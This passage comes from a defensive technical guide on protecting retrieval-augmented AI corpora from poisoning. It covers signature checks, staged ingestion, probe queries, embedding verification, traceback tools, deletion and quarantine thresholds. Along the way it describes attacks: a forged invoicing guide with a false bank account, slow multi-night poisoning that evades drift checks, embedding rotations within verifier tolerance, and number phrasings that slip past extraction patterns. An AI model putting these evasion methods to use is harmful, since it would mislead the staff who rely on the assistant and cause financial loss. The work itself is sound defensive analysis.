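The test used 500 passages from Natural Questions, 63 attack documents and 200 questions. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for four of the five kinds of attacker.

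| Attacker | No defence | Signature checks only | Comparison with corpus only | Full RAGShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 13.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider who forges signatures | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid signature | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacker with valid provenance who knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

As expected, signature checks stopped the outsiders but not the attackers whose documents had valid signatures. Comparing new documents with the corpus stopped all four, so this test gives no evidence that signatures add protection beyond that comparison.

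The attacks were also weak. Even without a defence, they succeeded on at most 13% of questions, far below Zou and colleagues' results on a much larger corpus. There were only 63 attack documents for 200 questions, so many of the questions were probably never attacked. RAGShield's measured attack success rates of 0% are compatible with a true rate of almost 2%, so they cannot show that it is better than RobustRAG, which scored between 0% and 0.5% in the same test.

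Even that comparison is uncertain, because Patil tested simulated versions of RobustRAG and another rival, RAGDefender, and the real systems may perform differently. Patil also simulated the signatures, using HMAC, which creates and checks a code with the same secret key. Anyone who broke into the server that checks HMAC codes could use its key to forge them, whereas a server that checks true digital signatures needs only the public key. The simulation also leaves out issuing keys, replacing lost ones and cancelling stolen ones.

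#### Edits to documents already in the corpus

In another test, an insider changed one number in each of 20 existing passages, for instance from 1788 to 1789. This attack succeeded on 17.5% of questions. RAGShield compares only new documents with the corpus and treats existing ones as sound, so it never examined the edited passages.

Patil reports this as a design failure and suggests recording every document's hash when the system goes live, then requiring a new attestation for each change. The suggestion matches a NIST control on managing system changes. These measures would stop someone who can write to the storage but has no key. A dishonest editor with a valid key could still attest to their own edit, so the company should require a second person's signature for changes to payment details.

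The comparison also fails if the corpus contains poisoned documents before anyone turns on the defence. On a corpus of roughly 225 documents, Patil found no successful attacks when up to four were poisoned. The attack success rate was 5.7% with 11 poisoned documents, about 5% of the corpus, and 12.9% with 22 or more.

An attacker could get this effect by poisoning less than 5% of a large corpus, because the defence compares a new document with others on a similar subject, and there may be few of those. If the corpus contains only one genuine page with the supplier's account number, two forged pages planted earlier would outnumber it. A company that installs such a defence on an old corpus should therefore first check the corpus's most important facts by hand.

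### Does success fall with the share of signed documents?

The first version of *RAGShield* includes a theorem that puts an upper limit on the attack success rate. If p is the share of documents with valid signatures, then:

ASR with the defence ≤ (1 − p) × ASR without it

If an attack succeeds 97% of the time and 99% of the corpus is signed, the formula gives a limit of about 1%. It appeals to operators because each newly signed document appears to make the corpus safer.

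It does not fit how these attacks work, because their success rate does not depend on the share of the whole corpus that is signed. Suppose a corpus contains a million documents, 990,000 of them signed, and an attacker adds five unsigned ones aimed at a single question. If the job blocks all unsigned documents, the five never enter the corpus and the success rate is zero, whatever the value of p. If the job admits them at full weight, they compete only with the few chunks closest to the question, so they may succeed about as often as they would without signatures. If it admits them at a lower weight, the outcome depends on how many trusted chunks answer that question, as in the earlier calculation.

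The company could lower the theorem's limit by adding signed canteen menus to the corpus, although they would not change what the buyer's question retrieves. Raising the signed share from 50% to 90% this way would cut the limit from 50% to 10% of the undefended rate.

The formula would make sense if p were the probability that signature checks stop a given attack, and each attack relied on one document. It would still fail for attacks that use several documents. If the checks stop each document with probability 0.9, independently of the others, at least one of five gets through 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), but the formula gives 10%. This difference matters because one document can often mislead a model.

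Insiders are a further exception. In a fully signed corpus p is 1, so the theorem gives an ASR of zero, but in the paper's own test, signature checks did nothing against an insider. The later version of *RAGShield* includes a proposition that an attacker with a valid key does exactly as well against a signature-only defence as against no defence. The theorem could therefore apply, at most, to attackers without a key.

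The number of people and systems that can write about each important subject is more useful to an operator than the share of the corpus that is signed. If 99% of the corpus is signed but any supplier can add an unsigned page about payments, an attacker would choose that route.

### Changing one number

The later version of the paper focuses on insiders who change a single figure. Patil altered numbers in government-style passages to make 174 pairs of texts, then measured the similarity of each pair with two embedding models, which gave averages of 0.9989 and 0.9979. In one pair, raising a tax deduction by $50,000 still gave a similarity of 0.9998. Small changes to a number changed the embedding about as much as large ones.

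Many embedding models produce a passage's embedding by averaging the values they compute for its tokens. If the account number takes up 4 of a passage's 200 tokens, changing it moves the average by at most 2% of the largest change in any one token's values. The paper's proof assumes that the other tokens' values stay the same, which is not strictly true of modern models because each token's values depend on the words around it. The measurements still support the conclusion, since all 174 similarities were about 0.97 or higher.

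This casts doubt on the first version's claim to catch subtle numerical edits. Its contradiction check covers only documents with a similarity between 0.55 and 0.92, so a copy with one altered number is too similar to be checked. A separate check on the size of numbers flagged 47 anomalies in the first test, and it may have caught forgeries that the contradiction check skipped. But in the later version's experiments, detection based on embeddings alone, which the paper labels "v1", missed 79 of 100 attacks. The first version's success is therefore weak evidence that it would catch an insider who copies a genuine page and changes one digit.

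The later version compares the numbers directly. For each figure in a document, it records what the figure describes, any qualifier such as "single filer", the value and the unit. It then looks for the same item in documents from other sources and flags any value that differs. On 2,742 passages from US tax publications, this caught all 430 attacks, including edits to existing documents, while the check based on embeddings alone missed 351 of them.

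The tax publications suit this method unusually well because several of them repeat the same figures, and the figures change on a known schedule. Patil also extended the patterns that identify what each number describes after examining the cases they had missed in these publications, so the patterns might do worse on other documents. The reported false positive rate of zero comes from 100 Wikipedia passages that contain no government figures, so the comparison never ran. The rate therefore doesn't show how often genuine updates would raise an alarm.

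The comparison leaves out entries from the source being checked. If a dishonest employee changes the only page with the pump supplier's account number, the system has nothing to compare the new number with, so it marks the number as unverified, not suspicious. Payment records from another system would solve this, as long as the same employee cannot edit them.

An attacker can also write the number in a form that the extraction patterns miss. Of 139 attempts to evade the patterns, 43 worked, with wording such as "fifteen thousand five hundred dollars", "$15.5K" or "103.3% of the prior year amount". Patil argues that a language model may also have trouble with such wording, which would weaken the attack. That is plausible for the percentage, but a current model should have little trouble with "$15.5K".

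### Reputation, and the RAG-H experiment

Tiers are usually fixed in advance, but an operator can also adjust a source's weight according to its record. A simple reputation score is:

reputation = (confirmed documents + 1) / (confirmed + rejected + 2)

A new contributor starts with a score of 0.5. A supplier with 48 confirmed documents and none rejected has a score of 0.98. If its next document is a forged invoicing guide and someone catches it, the score falls only to 0.96. An attacker could exploit this by submitting accurate documents for months before a false one, or by taking over an account that already has a good record. The company should suspend a source after a serious forgery instead of only lowering its score, and limit how much even a reputable source can add. It should also keep separate scores for separate subjects, because a long record of accurate pump manuals is no reason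 to accept new bank account details.

Ceraku's *RAG-H* describes a system for security analysts, who rely on reports of varying quality about hackers and software flaws. When ingesting a document, the system combines signature checks, format checks and the source's reputation into a trust score. It rejects documents with low scores, labels those with medium scores as low confidence, and admits the rest normally. A source's reputation rises or falls as analysts confirm or reject its documents.

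When a user asks a question, the system shortlists documents by similarity to the question, then reorders them by credibility. A document gains credibility when other documents support it, and support from credible documents counts for more. A planted report that no other document supports should therefore move down the list, although an attacker who can plant several reports could write them to support one another.

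The experiment used 100 automatically generated questions and a corpus of 300 documents, 90 of them poisoned, although the description of the set-up gives a range of 200 to 500 documents. GPT-4o-mini received five documents for each question. The median share of poisoned documents among the five was about 0.6 in the ordinary system and about 0.4, or two out of five, with RAG-H. This reduction may not be sufficient, because one persuasive document can be enough to mislead a model.

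The result provides little evidence about the checks at ingestion, which Ceraku did not test separately. The corpus still contained plenty of poison when the retriever searched it, so either those checks had admitted it or the test bypassed them. Ceraku also cites the lack of poison in results from the clean corpus as confirmation that ingestion had removed it, but that corpus never contained any. The analysts' feedback was simulated, so the experiment does not show how well reputation scores would work with real analysts, who make mistakes and may not review every source.

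RAG-H also answered fewer questions correctly than the ordinary system on the clean corpus, and its accuracy fell more sharply when poison was present. Ceraku attributes this to deliberate caution, because the system declines to answer or refers the question to an analyst when the evidence is weak, and the test counts each refusal as an error. A refusal may well be better than a wrong answer to a question about blocking a suspected attacker's computer. But the accuracy figure does not separate refusals from wrong answers, so it does not show how many harmful answers the system prevented or how many good ones it withheld.

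## Staged ingestion runs, rollback and removal

A forged invoicing guide from a supplier's hacked account may pass every check on its text and source. The company can still catch it by testing, before buyers can search the guide, how it would change the assistant's answers.

In a staged run, new documents become searchable only after the whole batch has passed its checks. The nightly job adds the batch to a staging index, which is a copy of the live index that users can't query, and runs the checks there. If the batch passes, the staging index replaces the live one, a step called promotion.

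Quarantine works on single documents, so the job might hold three suspicious files and promote the other 19,997. Staging holds all 20,000 until the tests finish, including those that no scan flagged. A backup is a copy of an index that was already live, so it helps the company recover lost data but doesn't keep poisoned documents from reaching users.

### From source file to live index

Data engineers use the same pattern for business data and call it write-audit-publish. They write new data where readers cannot see it, audit it there, and publish it only if it passes. For a retrieval corpus, the job goes through these steps:

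1. Record each file's source, hash and time of arrival.
2. Open the file in an isolated process and extract its text.
3. Scan the text and quarantine suspicious documents.
4. Chunk and embed the remaining documents into the staging index.
5. Run probe queries, a fixed set of questions, on the old and new indexes and compare the results.
6. Switch users to the new index in one step.
7. Keep the old index.

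The switch has to be a single step because a gradual update could give a buyer page one of the new guide and page two of the old one. Vector databases such as Qdrant and Milvus support this with aliases. The assistant always queries the same name, and the operator changes which index that name refers to.

Some live systems already publish this way. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a support assistant with a pointer that always leads to the latest snapshot of the help articles, while older snapshots stay in storage. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who submit protein structures to a public archive. The system hashes the source files, rebuilds the whole index if any hash has changed, and then replaces the old table with the new one.

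The help desk uses the swap to avoid downtime. Without an audit between the rebuild and the swap, a system like this would publish a poisoned page like any other. AWS's recommended design cleans each file in a separate upload area, but saving the cleaned text can automatically start indexing. This design checks files one at a time and never tests how the batch affects the answers.

A second index takes fairly little storage. A million embeddings of 1,024 four-byte numbers take up about 4.1 gigabytes. The job can also copy the embeddings of unchanged documents from the old index and compute new ones only for documents that changed.

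### What 500 probe queries can show

Suppose the company keeps 500 probe queries, such as "Which account do we pay the pump supplier into?" The job retrieves the top five chunks for each query from both indexes. If the chunks and their order are the same, the model would receive the same prompt, so the job doesn't generate an answer. For the other queries, it generates an answer from each index and compares the two.

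| Result | Probe queries |
|---|---|
| Same top five | 440 |
| Different top five, same answer | 51 |
| Different answer | 9 |

A model may word the same answer differently each time, so the job should compare names, numbers and dates, not whole sentences. Running the probe queries twice against the old index shows how many differences arise by chance. The queries must also bypass any cached answers, or the job may compare an old answer with itself.

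To find what changed an answer, the job removes the new chunks from the prompt, one source at a time, and reruns the query. If the account number goes back to 40718823 when the job leaves out the supplier's new guide, the guide caused the change. An answer can also change because a chunk has disappeared. In that case, the job puts the missing chunk back and repeats the test.

Suppose six of the nine changed answers trace to a new travel policy, two to a revised pump manual and one to the invoicing guide. The human resources department issued the travel policy and expected those six changes. The answer changed by the invoicing guide is an account number, so it deserves far more attention. The company might stop a whole batch when the number of changes passes a limit, but that limit would count all nine changes equally.

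#### A question nobody probes

If no probe query is about the pump supplier's account, the forged guide will probably go unnoticed. At the 0.4% rate of side effects that Zou and colleagues measured, results would change for about two of 500 unrelated probe queries, well below the nine that change on an ordinary night.

The company can close part of this gap by writing extra questions from the new documents. If 300 documents have changed, a language model can write three questions for each document that the document answers, which adds 900 questions that night. At least one question written from the forged guide would almost certainly be about the account number, because a document has to be about the target question to rank highly for it. This method works less well against a planted instruction that takes effect only when the user's question contains a trigger word, since the generated questions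 may not contain that word.

Like the contradiction check, comparing answers also helps little with a new supplier, because the old index has no answer to compare.

#### Poison spread over many nights

An attacker can also avoid review by keeping each night's change small. Suppose the company holds a batch for review if at least two of the top five chunks for a probe query have changed. A vendor could publish one flattering page a night, changing only one of the top five chunks each time for a probe query about which pump supplier to use.

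| Night | Answer about the vendor | Chunks changed since last night | Chunks changed since the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One of three suitable suppliers | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A suitable supplier, often recommended | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Usually the best choice | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | The best choice | 1 | 4 |

The measured difference reaches the limit on the second night if each new index is compared with a fixed baseline (an older index that a person has reviewed), but never reaches it if each is compared with the previous night's index.

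The baseline goes out of date as genuine changes build up, so the company has to replace it from time to time. Someone should review the accumulated differences before each replacement, because if the job replaced the baseline automatically every month, the vendor's pages would become part of it.

#### An urgent correction

Suppose the pump manual in the corpus gives the maximum safe pressure as 800 psi instead of 80. The company can't wait for the next nightly run to correct this. It can remove the wrong page from the live index immediately, then put the corrected page through a short run with the usual parsing and scanning, a few relevant probe queries and a second person's approval.

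Adding the correct page without removing the wrong one may not help. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from 30 days to 60. Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the policy, so the retriever cannot identify the current one.

The staging index needs the correction too. If that night's job started building before the correction, promotion would bring back the 800 psi page.

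Fraudsters often claim that a change of bank details is urgent, so the company should let only named staff use the short run, and only when a delay could hurt someone. A new account number can wait until someone confirms it by phone.

### Changes between embedding and promotion

An attacker who can write to the staging index could alter it after the probe queries have run, so the job should make the index read-only before testing. The attacker might also change only an embedding and leave the text alone. For example, they could move the embedding of an old guide, which lists a closed account, closer to the buyer's question. Content scans would miss this because the text is genuine.

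*VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) surveys seven common vector stores and finds that none checks the content of its embeddings by default. The paper is mainly about insiders who hide stolen data in embeddings, but its defence, VectorPin, applies to any change made after an embedding is created. When the ingestion job creates an embedding, VectorPin signs a record containing a hash of the source text, the name of the embedding model and a hash of the embedding. Before promotion, a verifier with the public key can tell whether someone has changed the text, the embedding or the model's name, or forged the signature.

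The signature covers the exact numbers in each embedding, so even a tiny change makes verification fail. Statistical checks can miss small changes, and in Wanger's tests they did no better than chance at detecting small rotations of the embeddings. Compression also changes the numbers, so if a database keeps only compressed embeddings, the job has to verify the signatures before compression.

VectorPin assumes that the embedding was correct when the job signed it. An attacker who controls the embedding step or has the signing key can get a valid signature for a false embedding. Signatures on individual chunks don't reveal that a chunk is missing, so the job could also sign a list of all the chunks in the staging index and check the list at promotion.

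#### Does the embedding match the text?

*Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) examines assistants on small offline devices that receive text and ready-made embeddings in signed packages, in the case where the attacker signs the package. A checker can embed the text again and compare the results, but computers round numbers slightly differently, so even honest embeddings rarely match exactly. The checker therefore has to allow some tolerance, which an attacker can use.

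The two best chunks for the buyer's question have similarities of 0.81 and 0.78, which correspond to angles of 35.9° and 38.7° from the question. An attacker can therefore put the second chunk first by rotating its embedding just over 2.8° towards the question. If the checker accepts any stored embedding with a similarity of at least 0.99 to the recomputed one, it allows rotations of up to 8.1°, which is enough for this attack. A limit of 0.999 allows only 2.6°, which protects this question but not one where the angles of the top two chunks differ by less than 2.6°.

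In general, suppose m(q) is the rival chunk's angle from question q minus the best chunk's angle from it (2.8° in this example), and τ is the lowest similarity that the checker accepts. Then:

share of questions exposed = share with m(q) < arccos τ

An operator can use unaltered embeddings and a log of real questions to calculate the share of questions for which an attacker could move some other chunk into first place. This doesn't require running an attack. The other chunk may be harmless, and the attacker might not be able to make all of these changes in a single altered index.

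Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured these differences on five text collections with two embedding models. A tolerance just wide enough for rounding errors exposed up to 5.5% of questions, mostly because of duplicate documents. A looser tolerance, set to accept embeddings from a compressed version of the model, exposed 98% to 100% of them. In a test on a small computer, an attack within that looser tolerance reduced correct answers from 75% to 39%.

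For compressed indexes, a verifier can compare its own codes with the short codes that the database stores, allow a neighbouring code only where its own calculation is ambiguous, and then replace the stored codes with its own. This method accepted every honest embedding in the samples tested on three types of computer. A company that embeds its own documents could apply the same idea more simply by recomputing the new embeddings in a separate, trusted process and promoting only the recomputed ones.

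### Rolling back

Suppose the forged guide gets through, and the next morning the supplier says its account number hasn't changed. The company can point the alias back to the previous index before anyone knows which document was at fault, and the assistant stops using the guide within seconds.

Rolling back to an earlier index also undoes every genuine change made since then. If the company corrected the pressure limit yesterday, the old index may still list it as 800 psi. It may also contain documents the company has since deleted. The company should therefore keep a list of removed documents and urgent corrections, and apply it to any restored index before users can search it.

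Attackers can abuse rollback too. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) tested signed document packages for offline assistants. Signature and hash checks caught altered packages but accepted an older package, an expired one and one signed with a revoked key. An attacker who can't forge a new index might therefore bring back an old one with a known error.

Version numbers prevent this, as they do for a supplier's signed guides. To roll back legitimately from version 164, the company would republish the contents of version 163 as version 165.

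Rollback is much less useful when the company discovers the poison late. A buyer has no reason to doubt the account number, and the supplier may notice only when an invoice is three weeks overdue. If the company keeps seven nightly versions, all of them will contain the forged guide by then. Even if it kept an older version, restoring it would undo three weeks of updates, so it makes more sense to find the guide and remove it.

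### Tracing a wrong answer to its documents

The company may have logged which five chunks the model received when it gave the wrong answer. Someone can read those chunks and remove any that are poisoned, but the attacker may have planted others that rank just below the top five and would take their place. An operator who handles many reports may also want an automatic way to find poisoned chunks.

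*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGForensics, which starts from a question and the wrong answer that a user has reported. It retrieves the top five texts and uses a language model to check whether each one would lead to that answer, true or not. It sets aside the texts that would and retrieves again until it has five that would not. In the forged guide's case, it would flag the chunk containing 51906642 and keep searching for others.

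In tests of three attacks on three question sets, RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of texts correctly. Its accuracy stayed above 96% when the attacker added to the poisoned text either the correct answer or a sentence claiming that the text supports that answer. The tests used at least five planted texts per question. A single forged guide should be no harder to find, because the method checks each text separately. For the same reason, it could miss two documents that mislead the model only in combination.

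The wrong answer may also come from the model rather than from a document. To test this, the operator removes the flagged texts and asks the question again. If the answer stays the same, poisoning probably did not cause it.

#### Attacks that hide the connection

RAGForensics has trouble when the poisoned text does not state the wrong answer. In some attacks, the text contains an instruction that makes the assistant refuse to answer, and the same instruction can mislead the model that judges the text. Zhang, Xin and colleagues, several of whom also worked on RAGForensics, developed RAGOrigin to address this in *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025).

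RAGOrigin ranks the corpus by similarity to the question and has the model answer from the first five texts, then the next five, and so on. It stops when half of the groups no longer reproduce the wrong answer. If the first group reproduces it and the second does not, ten texts remain as candidates. Each candidate gets three scores:

- how similar its embedding is to the question's;
- how well a language model can predict the question after reading the text;
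- how well the model can predict the wrong answer after reading the text and the question.

RAGOrigin puts the three scores on a common scale, averages them and divides the candidates into two clusters. It treats the cluster with the higher scores as poisoned.

The table compares the two methods on Natural Questions, with nine attacks.

| | RAGForensics | RAGOrigin |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned texts missed, five attacks with a false answer | 0–1% | 0% |
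| Poisoned texts missed, four attacks that cause refusals | 61–80% | 0% |
| Harmless texts wrongly flagged | 0–5% | 0–3% |

The refusal attacks still succeeded on 68% to 93% of questions after the researchers removed the texts that RAGForensics had flagged, but on none after they removed the texts that RAGOrigin had flagged. Tracing one answer with RAGOrigin took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs and cost less than a tenth of a cent in model fees.

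The error rates apply only to the candidates for each question, not to the whole corpus. RAGOrigin's clustering divides those candidates into two groups even if none is poisoned. An operator who deletes the higher-scoring group after every complaint would sometimes delete good documents, so a person should read the flagged texts first.

#### Tracing without a complaint

TRACE, from Chen, Chen and colleagues' *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), checks retrieved texts for poisoning before the model answers, so it doesn't depend on a user report. It calculates which words in each text most strongly influence the model to begin an answer. If the same influential words recur across several texts, and a second calculation confirms their influence, TRACE raises an alarm. These words often include the false answer itself.

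With balanced settings, TRACE caught 88% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 13% of harmless questions, averaged over three models and three question sets. In a direct comparison, TRACE caught 95% to 100% of attacks and RAGForensics caught 85% to 99%, but TRACE used settings that favour catching attacks over avoiding false alarms.

Genuine documents can also agree with each other, which can cause TRACE to raise false alarms. Its false alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 questions where at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer. TRACE also requires a phrase to recur in three or four of the five texts, so it would miss the number in a single forged guide. It needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that use a model through an API usually do not have.

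### Deleting every copy

Once the company has identified the forged guide, it should block the file at its source before deleting the guide from the index. Otherwise, the next nightly job may add it again.

The guide may be split into 12 chunks, only one of which contains the account number, so the job should delete everything that came from the file. It can identify those chunks from the record of sources and hashes made in the first step of the staged run. Searching the whole corpus for 51906642 may turn up further copies, such as a support ticket with the guide attached or a wiki page where a clerk has pasted the number. A hash search would miss the wiki page because its text is different.

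Some assistants also write summaries or notes about earlier conversations and retrieve them later. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that deleting only the original record left the information in the summaries about as often as deleting nothing. Rewriting the summaries from cleaned records, deleting them, or replacing them with a notice each solved the problem.

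#### Cached answers

Many systems cache answers, storing them to reuse when someone asks a similar question. If a buyer asks for the account number at nine and the company deletes the poisoned guide behind it at eleven, a colleague who asks at two may still get the stored answer, without a new search of the corpus. *ConfusedPilot* also reported corrupted answers that persisted after the document was deleted.

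*Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that even reusing a stored list of search results is safe only while the corpus stays the same. *FinCacheServe* (2026), a design for financial documents, stores each answer with fingerprints of its evidence and the document versions, so the system can identify which answers depend on a document when it changes. The company could instead empty the cache at every promotion and after every urgent deletion. This takes some extra computation but doesn't require a record of which answer used which document.

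Deleting a stored answer does not help buyers who have already read it. If the company has kept its old indexes and a log of questions, it can work out who received the forged number and warn them. *LiveVectorLake* (2026) recommends keeping a full version history partly because an organisation may later have to show what information was available on a given date.

#### Checking that the document has gone

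After a deletion, the company should ask the original question again, in several wordings, and confirm that the document no longer appears. Vector databases seem to remove deleted records reliably. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) deleted records from five databases in 270 trials, and no deleted record came back in the top 40 results. They waited two to five seconds before checking the cloud services, which may take a moment to apply a deletion.

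Mukkuzhi and colleagues also argue that a deleted record still influences the results. They found that the average position of the top five embeddings shifted much more when they deleted the first result than when they deleted a similar record from outside the top five. But deleting one of the top five always brings another record into the average, while deleting a record outside them usually changes nothing. The same shift would occur in an index that kept no trace of the deleted record, which may explain why rebuilding the index didn't eliminate the shift. A better test would compare the results after deletion with those from an index that never contained the record.

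Deleted embeddings can remain on disk. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from a ChromaDB database, then recovered all 500 embeddings from its index file. A program that reconstructs text from embeddings recovered about a quarter of the people's names in 98 deleted biographies. Backups keep the same files. According to *Forget the Lineage* (2026), one version of the memory software mem0 also copies the text of a deleted memory into its history table.

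These remains cannot affect the assistant's answers as long as the database leaves them out of its results, so they matter less for a forged guide than for personal data. However, restoring an old backup brings the guide back unless the company then applies its list of removed documents. For confidential material, Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key on deletion, which reduced recovery to zero in their tests. The key needs careful handling because an ordinary database deletion can leave it readable on the disk.

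## Setting quarantine thresholds

A scanner scores each new document, and the company must choose a document threshold, the lowest score that keeps a document out of the index. If the threshold is 0.8, the job quarantines an invoicing guide that scores 0.85 and admits one that scores 0.75.

The job threshold applies to the whole batch. If the share of held or failed documents exceeds it, the job stops and leaves yesterday's index live. With a threshold of 1%, the nightly job would stop once it had held more than 200 of its 20,000 documents.

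### Suspicious documents and unreadable ones

Ordinary data tools have a setting that resembles a job threshold but counts only errors. In Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service, this setting is maxFailedItems, which the *IndexingParameters interface* defines as the number of items that can fail while the run still counts as successful. The default is 0, and −1 removes the limit.

The errors Microsoft lists include oversized or encrypted files, unsupported formats, fields of the wrong type, and documents that take too long to process. A forged invoicing guide causes none of these, so a run that indexes it counts as a complete success.

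Microsoft recommends a setting of 0 for production systems. If the corpus takes files from outsiders, one password-protected PDF can then stop the run, unless the operator has told the service to skip such files. A higher setting avoids this, but documents can go missing. If the setting isn't 0 and the service can't finish a document in the time allowed, it skips that document on later runs too. The operator should count failed and held documents separately and have someone review both lists.

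### How many alarms are false

Suppose a nightly batch of 20,000 documents contains 10 poisoned ones, and the scanner catches 90% of poisoned documents with a false positive rate of 1%. It quarantines 9 poisoned documents and about 200 harmless ones, so only about 4% of the quarantined documents are poisoned.

In general, if π is the share of the batch that is poisoned, d the detection rate and f the FPR, then:

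poisoned share of held documents = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Because π is so small, harmless documents dominate the result even when f is low. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about alarms for computer break-ins. In its example, 20 of a million daily log records come from intruders. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, two-thirds of the alarms are real. If the rate rises to one per 1,000, only 2% are real. Axelsson expected that so many false alarms would soon lead staff to ignore every alarm, but did not test this.

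If the company's reviewers can check 60 documents a night, the 9 poisoned ones leave room for 51 false alarms, so the FPR has to fall to about 0.25%. Raising the document threshold will lower the FPR, but it will also let more poison through. The scanner might perform like this:

| Document threshold | Poisoned documents held (of 10) | Harmless documents held |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 50 |
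| 0.95 | 4 | 8 |

With these figures, the company should choose 0.8. At 0.5, the reviewers could open only 60 of the 209 held documents, and they would find two or three of the poisoned ones if they picked at random.

Ten poisoned documents a night is also a lot. If the company receives one a month, a scanner with 90% detection and a false positive rate of 0.25% produces about 1,700 false alarms for each poisoned document it quarantines. Reviewers could go weeks without seeing a real attack, which makes it harder for them to stay alert.

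### Choosing a threshold from test documents

An operator can choose the threshold by scoring a set of documents known to be harmless and finding the cut-off that flags an acceptable share of them. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) did this for a filter that checks pages returned by a search before a model reads them. They chose the threshold that caught the most pages with planted instructions while holding at most 0.5% of the harmless pages in a calibration set. That threshold, 0.973853, caught 80% of the pages with planted instructions and held 0.498% of the harmless ones.

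They then kept the threshold fixed and tested it on 300 new questions. The filter held back between 0.59% and 0.65% of harmless pages, depending on the retriever. If the false-alarm rate of a scanner at ingestion rose by the same proportion, a company that had planned for 100 false alarms a night would get 118 to 130. It is safer to plan for well below the number of false alarms that reviewers can handle and to measure the rate again after launch.

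Small calibration sets make the FPR estimate unreliable. If a scanner flags 5 of 2,000 harmless documents, the measured FPR is 0.25%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 0.6%. Flagging 50 of 20,000 narrows the range to about 0.2% to 0.3%. The company can collect that many documents in one ordinary night, but someone has to check whether the flagged ones are poisoned.

Poisoned examples are harder to collect than clean ones. *BiRD* (2026), a paper on another filter for retrieved documents, suggests generating them with existing attack methods. Testing a threshold on these examples shows how well it works against those methods, but documents from a new attack may score lower.

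### An attacker who sends five documents

If the scanner misses 10% of poisoned documents and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 41% with five poisoned documents and 65% with ten. Since one document can be enough to mislead a model, this chance is more relevant than the 10% miss rate.

Misses are often correlated, because an attacker may make all five documents in the same way. In the extreme case, the scanner either catches all five or misses all five. The chance that at least one gets through is then only 10%, but the chance that all five get through is also 10%, compared with 1 in 100,000 if misses were independent. Missing all five is worse than missing one, because the five documents could fill the top five retrieval results.

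Qian reports that the same perplexity cut-off caught 94.2% of documents made with one attack and 8.7% of those made with another. In a test set with equal numbers of each, the average miss rate would be about 49%. From that average, an operator who assumed misses were independent would put the chance of missing five documents in a row at under 3%. If all five were made with the harder-to-detect attack, the chance is about 63% (0.913⁵).

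The filter in *SearchInject* also missed some kinds of planted pages more often than others. With one retriever, about 15% of planted pages still reached the top ten after filtering, but the figure was 50% for pages whose instructions looked like ordinary questions about a text's sentiment. Zhou and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the filter, but they would presumably choose the kind of instruction that gets through most often.

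The company can also hold everything a source sent that night whenever the scanner flags one document, so the attacker needs all five to pass. This works best when the scanner's misses are independent, and it fails if the attacker sends each document from a different account.

### Admitting, holding or rejecting

The company can admit a document, hold it for a reviewer or reject it. PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, added a quarantine in 2024 partly because removing a package destroys its history. Mike Fiedler, PyPI's safety engineer, told the security firm Socket that quarantine lets administrators restore a package if a report against it was a false alarm.

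The cheapest choice depends on the probability p that the document is poisoned. Let L be the loss from admitting a poisoned document, R the cost of a review and G the cost of rejecting a genuine document. If reviewers are always right, the average costs are:

- admit: p × L
- hold: R
- reject: (1 − p) × G

Holding a document is cheaper than admitting it when p exceeds R/L, and rejecting it is cheaper than holding it when p exceeds 1 − R/G. The table assumes a review costs €5.

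| Document | Loss if poisoned | Cost of rejecting a genuine one | Hold above | Reject above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoicing guide | €20,000 | €200 | 0.025% | 97.5% |
| Web page with general background | €100 | €10 | 5% | 50% |

In the base-rate example, a flagged document has about a 4% chance of being poisoned. Admitting a flagged invoicing guide would cost about €860 on average, so a €5 review is worthwhile. Admitting a flagged web page would cost about €4.30, slightly less than the review. If the company could replace a genuine page for less than €5, holding it for review would never be worthwhile, because rejecting it would always be cheaper.

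These figures give both documents the same probability, but a flagged document is more likely to be poisoned if it comes from an open source. The scanner flags 90% of poisoned documents and 1% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of poison by 90. If 1 in 1,000 public web pages is poisoned, a flagged one has about an 8% chance of being poisoned, which is enough to justify a review. If 1 in 100,000 internal pages is poisoned, a flagged one has a 0.09% chance. The company can therefore use a higher document threshold for trusted sources, but not for their payment pages, because even at 0.09%, admitting a flagged page with a bank account number would cost €18 on average.

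The scanner's score is usually not p, the probability that a document is poisoned. Zhou and colleagues warn that their score is not guaranteed to match this probability, so a page that scores 0.97 may not have a 97% chance of being an attack. The company can estimate p from its own reviews. If 10 of 500 past documents that scored between 0.8 and 0.9 turned out to be poisoned, p is about 2% in that range.

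When more documents deserve review than the reviewers can handle, the reviewers should start with those where p × L is highest. An invoicing guide with a 1% chance of being poisoned would come well before a web page with a 30% chance.

### What reviewers catch

The cost calculation assumed that reviewers are always right. Qian asked ten people with research experience in language processing to rate 600 passages for suspiciousness. They flagged 56.7% of the poisoned passages made with Zou and colleagues' method, but only 14.7% of Qian's more fluent ones. They also flagged 7.3% of the harmless passages, and the difference between 14.7% and 7.3% could be due to chance.

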